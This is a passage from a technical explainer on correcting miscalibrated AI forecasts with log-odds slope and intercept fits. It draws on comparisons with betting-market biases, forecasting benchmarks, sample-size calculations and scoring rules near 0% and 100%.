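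GPT-5.1's single runs were very noisy. The model also estimated the probability that each event would not happen, and the two probabilities should have added up to 100%. Their sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points for single runs, and by about 11 when each probability was an average of ten runs. The slope correction increased the typical gap for single runs to 27 points, because it also magnifies random errors.

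Besides the number of runs, the two studies differed in their models, prompts, search tools and sets of questions. The GPT-5.1 prompt described the model as "a well-calibrated forecaster" and included a warning that scoring would penalise overconfidence. This warning should have encouraged hedging and made a slope above 1 more useful, so it is unlikely to explain the failure. GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3, or models may hedge less on the kind of questions in the newer set. The published results cannot separate these possibilities.

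GPT-5.1's forecasts may also have been too high. Lowering every probability by about 5% of its value, so that 80% became 76%, improved the score slightly, to 0.1498. The researchers calculated this reduction from the variation between runs rather than fitting it to outcomes. If the forecasts were too high throughout, a correction with an intercept might have done better than a slope, but the researchers did not test this.

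Averaging ten runs improved GPT-5.1's score by 0.0100, which is larger than the effect of the √3 correction on o3's score. Someone who can do extra runs should probably average them before fitting a slope, because averaging changes which slope is right.

### An offset for each source

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested corrections with more parameters. The forecaster was an agent that searches the web, keeps a written summary of the evidence, and updates a probability at each step. The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 ForecastBench questions, which gave 791 outcomes because some questions had several resolution dates.

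Murphy tried ordinary Platt scaling, with one slope and one intercept for all questions, and then a version with an offset for each of the nine sources of questions:

log-odds(corrected) = a + b × log-odds(stated) + offset for the source

A penalty on large offsets kept them close to zero unless the data strongly supported them.

Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found small gains in preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5. These were measured on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Platt scaling added 0.72 points when the prompt for market questions included the current market price and 1.48 when it did not. With the source offsets, the gains were 0.98 and 1.80. For a system with an index of about 70, these gains lower the Brier score by about 0.004 to 0.010.

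The larger gains without the market price make sense, because a model that sees the price can stay close to it. The price is usually better calibrated than the model, so there is less miscalibration left to correct.

Even these small gains may be slightly overstated. Murphy corrected each forecast using a fit to all the others. Many questions appear more than once, with different forecast or resolution dates, so the fit could include a near-copy of the question being corrected. Murphy acknowledges this and notes that the results do not establish how well the correction would work on new questions.

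According to Murphy, the model "tends to be overconfident" on Polymarket questions but underconfident on questions from the DBnomics database. The DBnomics questions here ask whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a later date. Murphy gives no figures for this difference, and it may not be evidence about language models. In the main tests, a simple statistical model rather than a language model made the DBnomics forecasts, using past temperatures at the same time of year.

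Source offsets can also compensate for hedging towards 50%, even though hedging is an error of the slope and an offset is an intercept, which raises or lowers every probability for a source. Only 11% of the Polymarket questions in the sample resolved as yes, compared with 88% of the DBnomics ones. A hedging forecaster's probabilities will therefore be too high on average for Polymarket and too low for DBnomics, so the Polymarket offset would be negative and the DBnomics offset positive.

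Murphy also considered pulling the average of several runs towards 50% when the runs disagreed. In a test of Gemini's forecasts without market prices, the best setting was no pull. This is weak evidence against overconfidence in the averages, but the options did not include pushing them away from 50% (extremising), so the test could not show whether that would have helped.

### Larger gains from weaker forecasts

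Metaculus recalibrated the forecasts of bots that competed on its platform in the first two quarters of 2025. A logistic correction improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were highly significant, and the first was more than twice the gain from applying the √3 correction to o3's forecasts.

If Metaculus fitted and scored the correction on the same questions, 0.016 would slightly overstate the benefit for new ones. A fitted line can hardly do worse than no correction on its own data, because a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 are among the options. But with 300 questions, a two-parameter fit to perfectly calibrated forecasts would improve their score on those questions by only about 0.001. A more serious limitation is that the owner of another bot can't tell from the 0.016 which way to adjust its forecasts, because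 correcting overconfidence, underconfidence or overestimation would each lower the Brier score.

The gain from a correction depends heavily on how bad the original forecasts were. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted a slope and an intercept for each model in each scientific domain and scored the corrected forecasts on data not used in the fit. Brier scores fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for four untrained models, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for three trained models.

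Forecasts can still be poor after a large improvement. In that study, Qwen3 scored 0.2315 after the correction, not much better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The remaining calibration error accounted for only about 0.004 of the score. Most of the rest came from Qwen3's limited ability to tell which outcomes would happen (AUROC 0.658), which no slope or intercept can improve.

*Change My View?* (2026) found something similar when language models predicted whether an online argument would change someone's mind. Rescaling the outputs with a small amount of data lowered the Brier score of Llama 3.1 70B from 0.312 to 0.238 and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.282 to 0.236. The reference forecast, at about 0.231, was still better than both. The smaller model was clearly ahead before the correction but the two were almost equal afterwards, so most of the difference between them had been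 in calibration.

### One parameter or two

None of these studies of event forecasts directly compares a correction that fits only a slope with one that fits both a slope and an intercept. There is some evidence from other uses of language models on what the intercept adds, but it may not apply to forecasting.

*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) corrected models' confidence that their changes to code were right. Correcting with a slope alone sometimes gave a larger calibration error than using a slope and an intercept, by up to 19 percentage points, and a Brier score up to 0.06 higher. For the model CodeLlama-70b, the calibration error on one measure of success was 18 points with a slope alone and 4 points with both. On another measure, the slope alone did slightly better, with an error of 2 points against 5. The paper concludes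 that there is usually no need to restrict the correction to one parameter, because the two-parameter version includes the one-parameter version as a special case.

That argument holds when there is enough data to estimate both numbers well. It matters most when the main error is overestimation, as in the 100 conjectures.

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion and favours temperature scaling, because that method keeps answers in the same order of confidence. Across nine datasets, Platt scaling often reduced calibration error more than temperature scaling did, from over 40 percentage points to under 3, but its Brier scores remained high.

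Platt scaling with a positive slope also keeps that order, so preserving it is not a strong reason to drop the intercept. The high Brier scores may mean that the original confidence carried little information, which neither Platt scaling nor temperature scaling could have added.

A slope can also make estimates worse when there is little to correct. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling consistently improved Llama's Brier scores on two sets of factual questions where the model had been poorly calibrated. On a third set, SQuAD, it often made them slightly worse.

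### Sharing parameters between groups of questions

The right correction may vary by subject or source, as it does for market prices. An analyst could then fit a separate correction for each group, but this requires a lot of data, as the tennis example showed. A compromise is to calculate both a common value and a separate value for each group, and to rely more on the separate value as the group's record grows.

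*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) gives a group's own value a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of resolved questions in the group, and gives the common value the remaining weight. The table applies this rule to an invented example in which the common slope is 1.2 and the group's own data give a slope of 1.8.

| Resolved questions in the group | Weight on the group's own slope | Slope to use |
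|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.20 |
| 10 | 17% | 1.30 |
| 50 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 200 | 80% | 1.68 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1.77 |

The number 50 sets how cautious the rule is, and its best value depends on how much the groups' true slopes differ. If each question provides as much information about the slope as one tennis match did, 50 is about right when the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the number should be more than 400, and most groups' estimated slopes should stay close to the common slope.

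Tiwari and colleagues used the rule to weight forecasts, not to set slopes. They combined existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models with those of four language models, using separate weights for each of nine sources. After calibration, the best language model on its own had a Brier score 25% higher than the existing forecasts. Adding the language models still improved on those forecasts by 3.35%, with a 95% interval from 1.80% to 4.90%.

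Most of that improvement came from combining the forecasts, and separate weights for each source added less. Tiwari and colleagues show mathematically why small differences between groups are hardly worth pursuing. Ignoring estimation error, the benefit of a separate weight grows with the square of its distance from the common weight, so halving the distance leaves a quarter of the benefit. Estimation error reduces the benefit further.

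The study also calibrated the existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on their own, using both a slope and an intercept. This produced a Brier score of 0.07573, almost the same as the 0.07556 from isotonic regression. The study did not correct the language models' own forecasts in this way.

The testing method used by Tiwari and colleagues would suit a slope correction well. They went through 4,974 questions in date order and fitted every parameter only to outcomes already known on the day of each forecast. They left the combined forecasts uncalibrated until 150 suitable results had accumulated. Alur and colleagues and Murphy instead left out one question at a time, which lets later outcomes influence the correction of earlier forecasts, something impossible in actual use.

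## What changes when no one bets against the estimate

A sceptic might object that a correction for betting prices has nothing to do with AI forecasts. On this view, prices are biased because of how people trade bets. Since nobody trades against a model's estimate, the sceptic would conclude that its errors have other causes and that a formula designed for prices would fit them only by luck.

This is a good reason not to use a slope from a betting market, but a weaker reason to reject the formula, because one leading explanation of the bias doesn't involve trading and fitting a slope requires only forecasts and outcomes.

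### Explanations that need a counterparty

In racing pools, the odds depend on how bettors divide their money, and disagreement among them is enough to produce the bias. The economist Mukhtar Ali showed this in 1977, and *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026) explains the reasoning. Suppose the favourite in a two-horse race has an 80% chance, the track keeps nothing, and bettors' estimates range evenly from 70% to 90%. If the odds matched the true chances, half the money would go on each horse, which would pull the odds towards even. The odds settle when the favourite's price, the probability implied by its odds, equals its share of the money. This happens at 75%, which leaves the longshot priced at 25% although its chance is only 20%.

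If the true probability is p and estimates range evenly from p − σ to p + σ, the price is

price = (p + σ) / (1 + 2σ)

The bettors are right on average, yet the price is too close to 50%. In the example, a slope of 1.26 would correct it.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) reached the same result for exchanges such as the Iowa Electronic Markets. Each trader in the model spends a fixed budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. A price of 75 cents means that traders with 75% of the money think the probability is above 75%. The average belief among all traders could be anywhere between 56% and 94%. For a price π, the limits are π² and 2π − π².

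Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that prediction market prices are usually close to traders' average belief under a broad range of assumptions. The gap depends on the traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs. A model's estimate isn't a market price, so it doesn't have this source of error.

Bookmakers who offer fixed odds, by contrast, don't have to set them according to how much is bet on each outcome. Whelan (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, shows that bettors' tastes and mistakes alone would not bias the odds if bookmakers competed freely and did not mind risk. A bookmaker who offered poor odds on longshots would earn unusually high profits, and rivals would offer better odds to win those customers.

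The bias returns if bookmakers dislike risk. A profit margin drives away more of the favourite's backers than the longshot's. With an 80% favourite, a 5% margin and the same range of beliefs as before, 29% of potential bettors back the favourite and 44% back the longshot. The bookmaker would lose heavily if the longshot won, so it offers worse odds on the longshot and better odds on the favourite. The bookmaker could remove the risk entirely only by matching the pool's prices, which put the favourite at 75% after the margin is removed.

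A bookmaker without competitors has another reason to shorten the odds on longshots. *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets* (Hegarty and Whelan, 2023) found that people who back longshots are less sensitive to the odds. Suppose the favourite's chance is 70%, beliefs range from 60% to 80%, and half the bettors back each side at fair odds. If the bookmaker cuts both odds by 10%, 11% of potential bettors still back the favourite, while 33% back the longshot.

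The bookmaker can therefore charge longshot bettors more. In one of Hegarty and Whelan's examples, the most profitable odds are 6% below fair odds for an 80% chance and 18% below for a 20% chance. Scaling the inverse odds to sum to 1 gives the favourite a 77.6% chance, which a slope of 1.12 would correct to 80%.

Explaining the bias by a taste for long odds also requires someone to take the bets. In Richard Quandt's 1986 version, bettors enjoy risk and would all choose longshots if every bet had the same average return, so favourites must offer better returns to attract any money. A model's forecasts have no equivalent to this adjustment in returns.

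### An explanation that could describe a model

Misjudged probability, the explanation that did better in Snowberg and Wolfers's test on racing bets, can occur without a market. A person who thinks a 2% chance is 3% has made the mistake before placing a bet. A language model could therefore make the same mistake, although it would need a market to affect a price.

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) proposed a mechanism that would pull a model's answers towards 50%. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of events, including the chance that both or either would happen. The answers broke the rules of probability in much the same pattern as people's do.

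Their explanation is that people and models both behave as if they drew a few samples from an underlying probability and combined them with a prior expectation centred on 50%. With N samples, a prior of strength β and an underlying probability p, the average answer is

(Np + β) / (N + 2β)

Ten samples and a prior of strength 1 turn 80% into 75%, the same price as in the betting pool. The two formulas are identical when σ = β/N, so you can't tell from the shape of an error whether a counterparty caused it, and a curve that corrects one error also corrects the other if its parameter is right. But there is no reason for β/N in a model to match the amount of disagreement among bettors.

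The evidence for this mechanism is limited. The models tested are old, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a theory based on random noise predicts the same pattern. A pull towards 50% also would not explain other researchers' finding that models are overconfident in their own answers.

### Errors that no trader corrects

A bookmaker who offers the wrong odds soon finds out. Whelan gives the example of a bookmaker who thinks a favourite has a 70% chance of winning when it has a 60% chance. Without a margin, the bookmaker offers the longshot at 3.33 instead of 2.50, so winning bets pay a third too much. Bettors rush to take the offer, and the bookmaker has to change the odds or keep losing money. Real bookmakers limit the size of early bets and use those bets to find their mistakes. When a model gives an estimate of 70% instead of 60%, no one bets against it, so there are no losses to reveal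 the error.

Betting does not remove every error, though. The favourite-longshot bias has persisted in racing since at least 1949, partly because betting against it is not profitable after the margin. On Kalshi, where contracts priced above 50 cents earned a small profit, Bürgi and colleagues found some signs that the bias was shrinking.

Corrections to market prices can also stop working once people know about them. Suppose a political contract costs 70 cents and a published slope of 1.83 puts its probability at 83%. Traders who believe the correction buy the contract until it costs about 83 cents. Anyone who then applies the same slope to the new price gets about 94%, which is far too high.

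A model's forecasts don't respond to a correction in this way. Because no one bets against them, a slope that works today should still work after it is published, as long as the model, the prompt and the type of question stay the same. The danger is that someone corrects the forecasts twice, for example by telling the model to make them more extreme and then adjusting them with the old slope.

The missing margin is a disadvantage, because the power method and Shin's method depend on it.

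### When an event and its opposite don't add up

A model that answers two questions separately may give a 55% chance that a shop will make a profit and a 55% chance that it won't, because nothing forces the two answers to agree. Random variation and the wording of the question can both create a gap, which is typically 22 percentage points in single runs of GPT-5.1.

In a market, traders would exploit prices that add up to less than the payout. If contracts on two opposite outcomes cost 45 cents each, anyone can buy both for 90 cents and receive a dollar whatever happens. Bookmakers prevent this by setting odds whose implied probabilities total more than 100%, and the excess, called the overround, is their charge for taking bets. A model's probabilities can total more or less than 100%, and they include no such charge.

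Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. They then built a simulated trader that adjusted the forecasts to remove such profits. This improved consistency on the kinds of question the trader targeted, but not on other kinds. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but adjusting the forecasts for consistency did not make them more accurate.

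Newer models can be very consistent when the question provides the evidence. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short records and asked for probabilities in separate conversations. The probabilities of all the possible outcomes usually added up to within 2 percentage points of 100%.

Potash also set a harder test, which compared each model's direct answer with the answer implied by its other probabilities. In one example, a newspaper has reported that a factory will stay open. The newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being a careful source. The factory has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closing must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. The average difference in log-odds between the direct and implied answers was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, or about 2 and 9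 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

The differences that persisted under new wording mostly varied from question to question and had no common direction, so Potash concludes that no fixed correction can remove them. They can still serve as a warning, because every model tended to be less accurate on questions where its answers disagreed more.

### OptimismBench

A much larger set of paired questions comes from Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*. They wrote 60 scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked 16 models for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of its opposite. Their measure, called skew, is

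skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

This equals the sum of the two probabilities minus 100. The skew ranged from −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. It was positive for 14 models and negative only for Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew "optimism", but the formula treats good and bad outcomes alike, so a model that overestimates only failures also gets a positive score. The table shows average answers from a smaller set of runs.

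| Model | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | 113.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | 109.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | 106.2% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | 105.0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | 103.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | 92.3% |

Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 both count as optimistic, although they gave bad outcomes a higher average probability than good ones. The scenarios are invented, so there are no results to show which of the two answers was further from the truth.

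The skew does show one kind of error without any results. The true probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, so the errors in the two answers add up to the skew. GLM-4.7-flash's answers were therefore about 8.3 percentage points too high on average, an overestimation that an intercept can correct. The skew doesn't show the slope, because if a model hedges by answering 70% for an event with an 80% chance and 30% for its opposite, its answers still add up to 100%.

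Treating the total as an overround would therefore give misleading corrections. GPT-5.4 gave one student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing. The power method would return an exponent of about 0.87 for those answers, which suggests overconfidence. For the model's average answers in the table, it would return about 1.15, which suggests underconfidence. Neither exponent measures how much closer to or further from 50% the forecasts should be.

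When a scenario stated the probability, for example by giving a university's acceptance rate, all the models repeated it and the skew was zero. Skew appeared only when the models had to estimate the probability themselves. It depended much more on the model than on the language of the question, varying by 7.2 points between models (one standard deviation) and by 1.5 points between languages for the same model.

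Training can change the direction of the gap. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with their chat versions. The skew fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen pairs and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama pairs. Llama-3.1-70B went from −3.1 to +12.2, although only about 60% of the base model's answers were usable. A new version with the same brand name may therefore need a different intercept.

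### A fit needs outcomes, not bettors

Recalibration doesn't depend on the cause of an error, so it can work on estimates that no one bets against. Medical statisticians fit the same line, in log odds, to predicted risks of disease. If events that a model gives 70% happen 81% of the time, a slope of √3 corrects those forecasts whether the cause is hedging, averaging or something in the training data.

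The reply holds only if the model keeps making the same kind of error on the same kind of question and enough questions resolve before the developer replaces it. If forecasts are about as informative as the matches in the earlier tennis example, a team that collects 250 results before each new version could estimate the slope only to within about 0.26. That might not be enough to tell a slope of 1.2 from no error.

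Le's slopes for Kalshi prices also changed with the subject and the time left before closing, even though traders could profit from mistakes. The sceptic's argument rules out only assuming that one of those slopes also describes a model.

### Training with a penalty for wrong forecasts

Developers can give a model something like a bettor's losses by training it on events with known outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions and automatically generated ones. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative of the Brier penalty. The table shows the results on 1,265 later questions.

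| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training with ReMax, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| After training with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax and GRPO are methods for training a model with rewards. Both trained versions were better calibrated than the original model but less well calibrated than the market. A version trained with ReMax on only 10,000 questions had a calibration error of 0.067, so combining runs was not the main reason for the improvement.

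The standard form of GRPO made the model overconfident, even though the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. GRPO samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model gives two answers, 90% and 100%. If the event happens, the Brier score for 100% is better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the score for 100% is worse by 0.19, so 90% scores better on average.

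Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences the same size, because with two answers the better one always gets +1 and the worse one gets −1. The 100% answer wins nine times out of ten, so training pushes the model towards it. Under standard GRPO without other safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

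Turtel and colleagues also simulated buying one contract per question, on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's estimate, with a one-cent charge for costs. The ReMax version made a profit of $52 on purchases of $433, while o1 made $39. Nearly all the ReMax profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents. When the market price implied high confidence, the model's bets did no better than chance. The simulation suggests that a model's forecasts can contain information missing from market prices even if they are worse overall, but no real trader had to accept these bets.

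The Brier penalty only partly replaces a counterparty. If a model gives 1% to an event with a 3% chance, its expected penalty rises by only 0.0004. A trader who sold contracts at 1 cent when they were worth 3 would lose an average of 2 cents on each one, and buyers would keep buying them. Bettors look for the most mispriced contracts and bet more on them, while training usually averages the penalty over all questions. The penalty also applies only during training.

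Some developers try to keep the feedback going. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system in which models forecast undecided events and receive a Brier penalty once the results are known. After eight consecutive days of training, the researchers compared each day's version on the same 500 questions and reported that training had improved the forecasts. These repeated penalties are closer to a bettor's continuing losses, although a model's errors could change each time it learns from new results.

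Another possibility is to reward a model for matching market prices, which are available before the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the choice between prices and outcomes as a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose the true probability is 80% and the market price is 75%. Each outcome is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a few outcomes give only a rough estimate of the probability. After 64 similar events, the standard error of their average is 0.05, the same size as the price's error. More outcomes would reduce the standard error further, but averaging more prices with the same bias wouldn't remove the bias.

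*Do Your Own Research* (2026) avoids this bias by hiding market prices during training and rewarding only accurate forecasts. The model has to rely on its research and what it already knows. However, the training questions exclude events priced below 10% or above 90%, so the model gets little practice with extreme longshots and favourites.

### Four models and a bookmaker

AI forecasts are not separate from markets when the models can read betting odds. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, studied four such models: Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok in its Expert Mode. About a day before each of the 104 matches, each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed an imaginary bet of up to $100. The researchers compared the forecasts with bookmakers' odds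 after removing the margin.

The models' probabilities for a win by the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. All four chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. The Brier scores below add the squared errors for all three results, so they are higher than the yes/no scores quoted earlier.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error, top pick |
|---|---|---|---|
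| Bookmaker odds | 0.4688 | 0.807 | not reported |
| Claude | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 0.116 |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 0.097 |
| ChatGPT | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 0.111 |
| Gemini | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 0.068 |

No model had a better Brier score than the market, although Claude and Grok had slightly lower log losses. The best three forecasters differ too little to be ranked after 104 matches. The odds were mostly opening prices from one bookmaker, so closing prices might have been harder to match.

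All four models were underconfident about the result they considered most likely. Claude's top picks were right 66% of the time, but its calibration error implies that it gave them an average probability of about 55%. With 104 matches, the standard error of that success rate is about 5 percentage points, so a calibrated forecaster would rarely show a gap this large. But the models forecast the same matches and made nearly the same picks, so the agreement among their results adds little evidence.

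The market's prices were underconfident in this tournament too. Favourites priced near 48% won 62% of the time, and those priced near 62% won 78%. Only the strongest favourites, priced around 81%, won about as often as expected. For a match priced at 48%, 27% and 25%, raising the favourite to 62% takes an exponent of about 1.9, whereas the exponents Goto and colleagues fitted for football were only 1.06 to 1.15.

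Favourites evidently had an unusually good tournament. A flat bet of $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, a return of 10%. In Hegarty and Whelan's much larger sample, even the bets most likely to win lost money on average. A slope fitted to this World Cup would mostly reflect that good run and would probably be much too steep for the next tournament.

Most bets against the market's favourite did badly. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but backed a result other than the favourite in 58% of its bets, and lost 24% of the money it staked on those. ChatGPT lost 14% on such bets and Gemini lost 12%. Ding and colleagues describe betting against the market as unprofitable for all four models, but their detailed results show that Grok gained 33%, though on only five bets. Favourites also did well in this tournament, which made it an especially bad one for betting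 against them.

### Bias inherited from prices

A model that copies a biased price also copies its bias. Suppose a model reads the odds on the earlier tennis match, removes the margin by simple division and gives the longshot 23.8%. The right figure is 21%, so the model's estimate has to be corrected with the same slope as the market's, 1.14. A slope taken from betting markets could be right for a model in this case, because the model's estimate is a betting price.

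A model that combines the price with its own research needs a smaller correction. If it gives equal weight to the market's log-odds and its own unbiased estimate, the right slope is about 1.07. If the model has already corrected the longshot to 21%, applying a slope of 1.14 lowers it to 18%, which is too low by as much as the original price was too high.

High correlations do not prove that the World Cup models copied the odds. Gemini mentioned the market in only 12% of its forecasts, yet its probabilities followed the market closely. Models and bookmakers both use information about team strength, so their probabilities would often agree even if neither used the other's. Gemini may also have drawn on articles that used the odds.

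A better test would run the same model on the same matches with and without access to betting odds, and fit a separate slope to each set of forecasts. If the model inherits its bias from the market, its slope should move towards the market's when it has access to the odds. The test would need thousands of matches, because the slopes of football odds are typically so close to 1.

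## Fitting and checking the correction near zero and one

A slope correction changes very low and very high probabilities the most in relative terms. A slope of 1.5 changes 40% to 35% and 1% to 0.1%. An insurer covering 10,000 risks at 1% each would expect 100 claims before the correction and 10 after.

Uncertainty about the slope also matters more near zero and one. With a slope of 1.2 and the tennis example's margin of 0.13 on either side, the correction could turn a stated 40% into anything from 36.8% to 39.3%, and a stated 1% into anything from 0.22% to 0.73%, a more than threefold range.

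Forecasts nearer the middle usually determine the estimated slope. A forecast of 50% provides no information about the slope, because the correction leaves it at 50% whatever the slope is. The information per forecast is proportional to p(1 − p) times the square of the log-odds, a product that peaks at about 8% and 92%. A forecast of 1% provides half as much information as one at the peak, and a forecast of 0.1% provides about a ninth.

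Market studies often leave out the extremes. Le used only trades between 5 and 95 cents, because a one-cent step near the ends is so large on the log-odds scale (0.70 between 1 and 2 cents, against 0.04 between 50 and 51). Excluding the extremes is a sensible way to measure a slope, but it provides no evidence about prices outside that range. For example, the sample can't show whether a price of 2 cents on a political contract corresponds to a probability of 0.08%, as Le's slope of 1.83 implies.

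### How many forecasts a check needs

Suppose a model gives 2% to many events that really have a 4% chance. To detect this with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, an analyst needs about

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

forecasts, where p₀ is the stated probability and p₁ the true one. With 0.02 and 0.04, n is about 480. Those forecasts would produce about 10 events if 2% were right and 19 if 4% were right. The table shows the number needed for other errors that roughly double the odds.

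| Stated | True | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 70 |
| 20% | 33% | 80 |
| 2% | 4% | 480 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 4,950 |

Checking the 2% forecasts alone requires 480 results, and few forecasters have that many. The spring 2026 bot tournament described in Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* had 297 scored questions, and 56% of the question set was yes/no. That makes about 170 yes/no questions across all probabilities.

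The forecasts must also be independent. Le found that standard errors for the Kalshi slopes were around 50 times larger after accounting for trades on the same event. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so about 2,500 of those trades carried as much information as one independent trade.

A clean record at the extremes is also weak evidence. If none of 100 events given a 1% probability happens, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

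An analyst can pool forecasts to check small probabilities, for example by adding up the stated probabilities of all forecasts below 5% and comparing this expected number of events with the number that happened. Weather forecasters use a similar check, the ratio of actual to expected events, for extremes such as record heat, as *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) describes. Extremes need a separate check because forecasts can pass the standard calibration tests and still be unreliable for them, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains.

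### Brier score and log loss near zero

Giving 1% to an event with a 3% chance adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier penalty, as in the earlier example of the trader. The expected log loss rises by

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.013

A forecast of 42% for an event with a 50% chance adds the same 0.013 to log loss, but it adds 0.0064 to the Brier score, 16 times as much as the error at 1%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains that the two scores differ because the Brier score depends on the absolute gap between two probabilities and the log score depends on the relative gap.

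For the 1% forecasts alone, the Brier score and log loss give an analyst the same information, because both depend only on how many of the events happened. Averaging over all the forecasts hides the error. If 50 out of 1,000 forecasts are 1% and should be 3%, correcting them improves the average Brier score by 0.00002 and the average log loss by 0.0007. Even the improvement in log loss is small, so neither average can replace a separate check of the forecasts near zero and one.

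The Brier score can also rank a reckless forecast above a cautious one. In an example from *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017), an event has a 10% chance of happening each day. Over 100 days, a forecaster who always says 0% has an expected Brier penalty 1 point above the minimum, while one who always says 25% has a penalty 2.25 points above it. Under log loss, the penalty for saying 0% becomes infinite the first time the event happens.

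*The problem with the Brier score* goes too far in concluding from similar examples that nobody should use the score to calibrate forecasts because it encourages probabilities that are too small. The true probability still has the lowest expected Brier penalty, but the penalty is so flat near zero that errors there have little effect on a fit based on it.

To use log loss, the analyst therefore has to replace any forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) used the Brier score instead because no replacement was easy to justify. If the event happens, replacing a 0% forecast with 1% gives a log loss of 4.6, while replacing it with 0.01% gives 9.2. It is best to choose the replacement before seeing the results.

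*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of proper penalties for comparing estimates across many orders of magnitude. These are intended for much rarer events, such as a harmful output that a language model produces once in millions of inputs.

### A worked fit

Suppose an analyst has 1,800 forecasts from one model, each on a different question. The model's low probabilities are right, but its high ones are too high. All the numbers in this example are invented.

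The analyst first chooses log loss as the penalty because errors near 0% and 100% matter here. With log loss, one very wrong forecast can have a large effect on the fit. With 250 forecasts as informative as the tennis matches, a single event that happened after the model gave it a 0.1% probability would lower the fitted slope by about 0.12. The analyst should therefore examine the worst misses before trusting the slope.

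The analyst then fits the corrections to the 1,200 earliest forecasts and keeps the 600 latest for checking. If the model had forecast some questions several times, all the forecasts on one question would have to be in the same set. The outcomes of the earlier forecasts must also be known before the first of the later forecasts is made.

Fitting the correction to forecasts made after the event is risky. One developer quoted in Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* warns that web searches on resolved questions leak the answers. A leak makes the model look more accurate than it will be on live questions, so the fitted slope is too high.

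The analyst then fits three corrections, from simplest to most flexible. The slope-only correction has a slope of 0.725. Adding an intercept gives a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.38.

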